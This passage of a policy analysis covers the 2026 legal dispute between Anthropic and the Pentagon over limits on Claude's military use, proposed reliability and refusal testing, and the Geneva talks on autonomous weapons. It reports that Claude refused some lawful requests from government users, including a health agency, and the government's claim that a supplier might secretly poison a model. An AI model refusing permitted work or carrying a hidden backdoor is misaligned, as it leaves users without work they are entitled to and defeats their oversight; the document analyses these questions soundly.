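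The missing definition does less harm to assurance, because the British directive on dependable AI bases its duties and approvals on risk. A drone like the Altius would need an assessment under either setting, and so would the headquarters software that picked out the building. But project teams can dispute a risk rating too. The American review has an advantage here because senior officials must review a drone that chooses and attacks its own targets, even if its makers consider the risk low. Britain could add a similar requirement without defining an autonomous weapon, for instance by sending any system that selects or ranks targets for attack to the second permanent secretary.

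## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Directive 3000.09 allows the Pentagon to field a weapon that chooses its own targets if senior officials approve it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, its supplier of the Claude language models, fought over whether Anthropic could contractually prohibit the models' use in such weapons.

### From contract to ultimatum

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the dispute, and the facts it sets out are mostly undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some uses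 that its terms for ordinary customers did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

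Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

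Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but said it had not accepted. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a profile of anyone.

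The same day, according to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore over uses that the department said it did not want. The two sides also meant different things by surveillance. Parnell was ruling out surveillance that he considered illegal, but an "all lawful uses" clause permits buying records in bulk if that is legal.

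### The measures against the company

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

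The formal risk assessment came after the announcement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had been negotiating the contract with Amodei. On 2 March, he completed a four-page memo describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat", and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the company received a letter about the designation that day but did not receive the determination behind it until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

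### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Much the same, but also extract data or otherwise "manipulate" the product |
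| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She read the statute before her as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at open disagreements over contract terms. The government first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic produced undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but Lin noted that the Pentagon tests every new version before approving it. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising it.

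In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of military AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court's final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether it would perform as needed. The majority held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its speech.

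The statute before the appeals court is worded more broadly, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the judges also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. In the military incident, Michael took an Anthropic executive's comment to a Pentagon software vendor as questioning a use the contract allowed. The record before Lin did not show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use.

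At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast.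 In early December, the appeals court's exclusion of Claude stood while Lin's order blocked the other measures. Even a complete victory would not bring Claude back to the Pentagon, because Lin's order leaves the department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

### Reliability, authority and acceptability

The argument over "all lawful uses" mixed three questions. The first is whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, which testers can investigate. The second is who may restrict a lawful military use, which is for contracts, Congress and the courts to settle. The third is whether such weapons are acceptable at all, a question of ethics and law that would remain even if Claude passed every test.

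Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, since he accepted that they might eventually be needed. He objected to surveillance mainly because he found it unacceptable, although Anthropic had also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a problem testers could check for. Hegseth answered both objections by accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Even if he was right about who should decide, a commander would still need to know how often the model picks the wrong target.

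Neither side offered much public evidence on that point. Anthropic said its view came from training and testing Claude, and in January Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation based on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But neither Amodei's public statement nor the court's account of the emails includes an error rate or a level of performance at which Anthropic would have lifted the limit. The department presented no evidence that Claude could safely control a weapon.

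The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each version of Claude before deployment. They gave it prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and with model baselines. The testers were independent of Anthropic but worked for the Pentagon or its suppliers. Lin's order describes no test for autonomous weapons that Anthropic and the Pentagon had agreed on, and no evaluator independent of both.

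Such a test would have been possible. The D.C. Circuit quotes a description of a weapon in which Claude would identify a military target, decide that the criteria for an attack were met, and launch the strike. Testers could measure errors in identification and in the decision to attack separately, using a simulation with civilian vehicles, decoys and jamming. Suppose the two sides agreed that Claude must attack wrongly in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. The number of error-free trials, n, needed to support that claim with 95 percent confidence comes from:

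0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000

If the trials were independent and even one ended in a wrongful attack, the testers would need to run more trials. A simulator could run 3,000 cases quickly, but the testers would still need field trials to show that the simulation was realistic. The results could not settle whether one wrongful attack in 1,000 is acceptable, or whether the company or the government should set the limit.

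To examine the department's worry that Claude might refuse a lawful order, testers could also give it several thousand lawful military tasks, count the refusals, and repeat the test with each new version. The health agency's experience is a good reason to do this, although it involved a version not tailored to government work. The count would not settle the dispute over the two prohibitions, which were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems.

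### The best case for each side

A developer can know about weaknesses that a customer's tests miss, because it has watched the model during training and seen where its safeguards fail. If it believes a use would endanger soldiers and civilians, it has a good reason not to supply the model for that use. Anthropic had also kept its two limits in place for about two years without preventing the Pentagon from using Claude widely, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. On this view, the department remained free to make every military decision, including whether to buy a different model.

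Anthropic's position would have been stronger if it had published measurements. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it knew less than the department about how Claude performed in classified work. Anthropic also stated no threshold, so the Pentagon couldn't tell what evidence would change the company's mind. Anthropic had said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which suggests that better test results might not have changed its position, at least on surveillance.

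The case for the government starts from accountability. Voters can remove an elected government that misuses force, but they can't remove a company's executives. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written by Thayer (2026) for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of an AI system that a mission depends on. According to Fox News, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, made the broader claim in April that the military needs "full access" to Anthropic's models if they are part of its sensitive systems.

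The most worrying example came from Michael, who told Lin's court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A Patriot battery facing incoming missiles could not wait for that call. It was also unclear whether the limit covered a missile defence that fires unless an operator stops it, because Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely".

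The armed forces also have their own weapons tests, legal reviews and operator training, and they know more about combat than an AI company does. But cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office have weakened this argument. It is also a better reason for refusing to buy Claude than for Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for the ban. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

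A contract could have dealt with reliability without giving Anthropic a veto. Anthropic would have listed the conditions in which it had evidence that Claude worked and the failures it knew about. The department could then have used Claude outside those conditions only after it had run its own tests and a named official had accepted the risk. Such a contract would not have resolved the dispute over surveillance, where Anthropic objected to the purpose as well as to the model's performance. It might also have left Anthropic supplying a model for a use it still considered unsafe.

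### Consequences for assurance

Anthropic already lacked access to classified use of its models before the dispute. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, recorded risk scores for prompts, but the company could not see them. A developer in that position learns about failures only if the customer or a contractor mentions them. The dispute probably made suppliers more reluctant to ask, though this is an inference from Michael's citing an executive's questions about an operation as evidence that Anthropic was hostile. According to Lin's order, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures could "chill open deliberation", but their warning does not show that behaviour changed.

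There is similarly little direct evidence of how the dispute affected the sharing of test results. The Pentagon ran its own evaluations, and Anthropic responded to its feedback and requests. With Claude gone, military testers have less reason to report its failures to Anthropic, and the company has less reason to investigate failures that matter mainly in war. Some cooperation with the government continued. In April, Anthropic was discussing its newer Mythos model with White House officials, and news reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

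Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Defense Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI for its classified systems. The Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration and early use of other companies' models adapted for the military.

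The Pentagon missed its target of removing Claude by the end of August because it was in so many systems. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported on 6 October that the department had stopped using Claude. Claude had been part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, where it helped sort and analyse intelligence.

Analysts who had learned Claude's weaknesses then had to learn those of another model. Suppose an old and a new model each mislabel 50 of the same 1,000 images, and their errors are unrelated. On average, both would mislabel only two or three of the same images (50 × 0.05 = 2.5), so nearly all of the new model's errors would be unfamiliar to the analysts. Real models are trained on similar data and probably share more errors than this. It is unknown whether the switch made analysts less accurate.

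The new suppliers' terms also matter for assurance. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in all new AI contracts, so OpenAI, Google and xAI presumably accepted it in some form. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. He was criticising a rival, so his opinion is weak evidence. Testers could check such a layer by sending it requests it should block and counting how many get through.

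The use of a security label in a contract dispute is the most clearly documented issue. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the job. Lin found no discussion of less drastic measures in the record, although the law required the department to consider them. Chiulli's memo on the Army's command network listed flaws that engineers could repair and an assessor could check, but Michael's memo identified no comparable defect for Anthropic to fix. Government lawyers later argued that the company might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, so accepting the "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed the supposed risk either.

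The appeals ruling could spread the problem to other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A contractor told to remove a "supply chain risk" may no longer know whether the supplier has hidden malicious code or refused a contract term. Contractors may then take such warnings less seriously, though this is only an inference. The danger would be greatest with malicious code, where they most need to act quickly.

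## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over autonomous weapons, first in a contract and then in two courts. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. A group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) does the detailed work. Its task for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the experts could write down what a treaty might contain without first agreeing to have one.

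### How hacking dropped out of the text

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces in part. Under one principle, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons, and "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". Data spoofing means feeding a system false data, such as a fake position signal. A state could satisfy the principle by considering these risks alone. In 2023 the experts added that human operators must have adequate training.

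The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, then developed a working draft and revised it after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says states should test and evaluate the weapons, train commanders and operators, provide understandable interfaces, and prevent and mitigate automation bias as much as possible. The draft doesn't mention hacking or spoofing.

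A few of the draft's clauses come close to addressing cybersecurity. Under one, a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. This restrains a system that learns in the field, but it does not rule out a change made by an intruder, who is also human. Another calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, but a remote off-switch gives an enemy one more thing to attack. The draft also prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. A lawyer could argue that this covers a weapon an enemy might take over, but the clause does not specify what an engineer should protect.

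The experts went through the practical clauses on 2 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of that morning, records 28 governments and organisations speaking, and none asked for a clause on cybersecurity. India cited the 2019 principle that mentions hacking, but only for its warning about terrorists. Turkey brought up jamming because it worried that rules against bias might discourage states from developing AI that can work despite jamming.

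Nobody explained the omission. One plausible reason is that several governments, led by the United States, were checking each clause against existing international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which has no specific rule about keeping intruders out of one's own weapons. The United States objected even to the clauses on bias as "not related" to that law.

### The fight over testing and training

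The UN's disarmament office lists a draft report dated 7 July and a revision dated 3 September (UNODA, 2026). The chair had suggested further changes in August, and most of the argument on 2 September was about those changes.

| Subject | December 2025 | July and August 2026 | What governments asked for on 2 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Should include "realistic simulations" | Chair drops "realistic" | Ireland, Mexico and Australia: restore it. Russia: simulations "in operational environment". Britain: simulations only when necessary |
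| Training | For the chain of command and human operators | For those in the chain of command and "in control" of the weapon | Britain: name the operators. Israel: remove "in control". United States: leave training to other paragraphs |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | All four restored | Pakistan, Brazil and Ireland: keep all four. India and Israel: keep the first two. China: keep only reliability |
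| Automation bias | Should prevent and mitigate it | Unchanged in substance | Ukraine: "must". United States: only mitigate it, where it may increase harm to civilians |
| Interfaces, instructions and training for staff | Should provide them | Unchanged in substance | Russia: "may" provide them, voluntarily |

The chair removed "realistic" partly because nobody had settled what it meant. He also wanted to confine testing to simulators, so that no state would treat a battlefield as a test range. Ireland replied that purely virtual simulations would not be enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggested simulations that represent the expected operational environment as far as feasible, and Belgium, India, Mexico and Singapore were willing to accept this. It is a better standard than "realistic" because testers can be asked to show what their simulation represents. But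 unlike the American directive on autonomy in weapons, it doesn't require anyone to play the enemy, so a simulator could reproduce the dust, rain and civilian traffic of a real district and still leave out decoys and painted roofs.

The December draft omitted predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and participants objected in January, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Pakistan gave the fullest argument for the four terms on 2 September. It argued that commanders have to judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful, so they must be able to foresee what the weapon will do (predictability) and expect it to do so consistently (reliability). If something goes wrong, investigators can establish who was responsible only if they can reconstruct what the weapon did (traceability) and why (explainability).

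Russia, the first government to speak that morning, had objected that it still did not know what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them. Some of the confusion was real. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain pointed out that afternoon that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing an AI system's data and decision logic, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Turkey objected to the chair removing "adequately" before "predictable", because nobody can guarantee how a learning system will behave. France, Australia and Singapore also wanted a qualifier. Turkey was right about the technology, but "adequately" means little until a state specifies the conditions under which the weapon has to be predictable. An operational design domain is meant to specify those conditions.

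The chair's revised draft of 3 September kept these ideas and added explanations of them. Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. Another change matters more for training. Previously, states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. Now they would ensure only that people can understand them, because understanding itself is hard to guarantee, as the chair explained in that morning's United Nations transcript. The United States had proposed similar wording the day before. Patriot would have met this weaker standard before 2003, because the Army's tests had revealed its misclassifications even though operator training left them out.

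The chair also deleted a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that a state could not use lawfully. Russia, Turkey and Israel had asked him to delete it, while Austria, Belgium, Brazil and New Zealand regretted its removal. The December version would have let states keep a small number of these weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, so red teams could have studied them.

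The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations (2026)), after another closed meeting that evening. The draft still covered testing, training, reliability and bias after the last clause-by-clause debate. Norway had noted that the testing paragraph was explicitly non-binding.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met from 16 to 21 November. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) reported that the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text had risen from over 40 to over 70 by the March session. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties among these states. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians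 "dangerously exposed".

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened during the week. Løvold openly favours a treaty, and some of his account of the closed sessions is second-hand. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, but most states supported negotiating a binding protocol (an addition to the convention) by 2028, and a dozen wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

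On Friday, diplomats considered a "framework protocol", although few seemed to know what that meant. Overnight, the proposal became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, diplomats were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

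States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft it, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist, a legal news site. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol.

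Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts more supporters than the August tally, although Jurist says the 98 either support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The campaign criticised the final mandate as diluted. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also saw little progress. But Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks.

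The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it had accepted the July draft, including the clauses on testing and reliability, as a basis for negotiations, but wanted two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be carrying only civilians when the weapon strikes in the afternoon.

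The new mandate does not specify what the instrument must contain, so the experts could write one that contains only rules on testing and training, or one that leaves those rules out.

### What holds the practical measures back

India complained on 3 September that some measures, including those on reducing risk, had received less attention than the definition of an autonomous weapon and the human role in using one. The record supports this, since the chair gave those two subjects evening sessions and the definition was still open on the last afternoon. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025) records an argument from the year before, when Austria warned against accepting a poor definition for the sake of consensus and the United States replied that the group could have both a good definition and consensus.

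The chair responded by treating the definition as a working one that states could change later. This let the experts draft the practical clauses, although the dispute left less time for them. The definition also determines which systems the clauses cover. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September that a weapon counts because of what it can do, whatever its makers intended. A drone with an optional autonomous mode would therefore count even if its owner planned never to use that mode. The December draft defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Headquarters software that recommends targets to an officer does not meet this definition, so the text would not require anyone to test it or train its users.

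Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, blamed the consensus rule for "an empty agreement" that would draw out discussions for years. The Swiss government defended the agreement on the grounds that the rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Both statements fit what happened in November, when a majority favoured negotiations but could not even keep the wording they wanted. Consensus has helped the practical measures more, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted a report that followed years of work on testing, training and bias.

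Løvold thinks states that want a treaty must now pursue it outside the Geneva talks. States took a similar route in 2013, when the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after three governments had blocked consensus. A treaty made this way could contain stricter rules on training, but it would not bind states that refused to join, which could include the largest military powers.

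Some supporters of a treaty worry that good testing will become a substitute for a ban. Stop Killer Robots urged caution in March about testing based on "realistic simulations", and on 2 September it told the experts that the response to algorithmic bias had to include a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC, which makes the case in more detail, finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. On this view, a low error rate in a simulator would not make such a weapon acceptable.

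The reply is that the two kinds of rule can work together, since a state needs test results to know whether it can limit a weapon's effects as the law requires. Campaigners and the ICRC mostly accept this, and both defended the testing and training clauses throughout. Most attempts to weaken the clauses came from governments that were also wary of a treaty. As campaigners feared, states dropped prohibitions while keeping recommendations on testing, but they also weakened some of those recommendations. The public debates contain no sign that anyone traded one for the other.

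Turkey feared the opposite, that practical measures would lead to a treaty. On 4 September it insisted that the experts' work must not lead to a binding instrument or become the basis for one. France had already assured colleagues that the text was not a treaty, but Turkey had good reason to worry, since the ICRC had called the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations and Ireland wanted the four terms kept so that future Irish diplomats could carry them forward.

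The fear affected the wording on training. Israel wanted the words "in control" removed from the training clause, partly because they might reopen the broader debate about human control. The chair had added the words to cover people who actually control a weapon but may not be part of the wider chain of command. Few people need training more, but the argument over a treaty made it harder to mention them. Still, neither Turkey nor the United States rejected practical measures altogether. Turkey accepted the clauses on bias as drafted, and the United States proposed its own sentence on testing.

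The remaining obstacle is that some states want to keep details of their weapons secret. Turkey said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. The United Arab Emirates wanted exchanges of legal-review practices to remain voluntary, and China asked to delete three of the four disputed terms, partly to avoid interference in domestic affairs. Russia called the clause on investigating incidents an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs. Pakistan replied that the mechanisms were internal and that each state could choose its own. Britain argued that voluntary exchanges about legal reviews could build confidence between states.

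The December draft supports Pakistan and Britain, since it encourages only a voluntary exchange of practices and makes allowance for national security and commercial secrets. Because it contains no request to publish test results, a state can say it has tested a weapon without giving others any way to check. States have good reason to hide a red team's findings, from which an enemy would learn how to defeat the weapon. They could share their methods with less risk, such as how many trials they ran, whether anyone played the enemy, and whether operators had to spot wrong outputs.

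### Forums that cover military AI more widely

States also discuss military AI in other forums, without trying to settle whether to ban autonomous weapons. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It covers decision-support software as well as weapons. States that endorse it say they should train everyone who uses or approves the use of military AI, so that they understand its limits, can judge its output in context and are less prone to automation bias. They also say they should rigorously test the safety, security and effectiveness of their systems throughout each system's life.

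The declaration is clearer than the Geneva text on operator training and cybersecurity. It covers the officer who approves an AI's recommendation, treats automation bias as a matter for training, and makes security part of testing. But it isn't binding, and it has no procedure for checking whether a state has done the training or testing.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar voluntary texts. The United States and China both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a text that called for robust testing and for training the people who operate military AI. Neither the United States nor China was among them. None of these texts would have banned a weapon, so the dispute over prohibition cannot be the only reason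 that governments avoid commitments on testing and training.

The UN General Assembly separated autonomous weapons from other military AI most explicitly. In December 2024 it voted 159 to 2 to ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Russia cast one of the two votes against. The resolution brought many more governments into the discussion and led to a report and further talks, but it did not require governments to train operators or secure systems.

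Separating the subjects has therefore produced broader and more precise language, but not firmer commitments. Some national rules go further, such as the American directive's requirement to certify weapon operators' training.

The experts in Geneva could borrow from these texts when they begin drafting in 2027. They could also restore the 2019 wording on hacking and spoofing, which the parties have already adopted by consensus.
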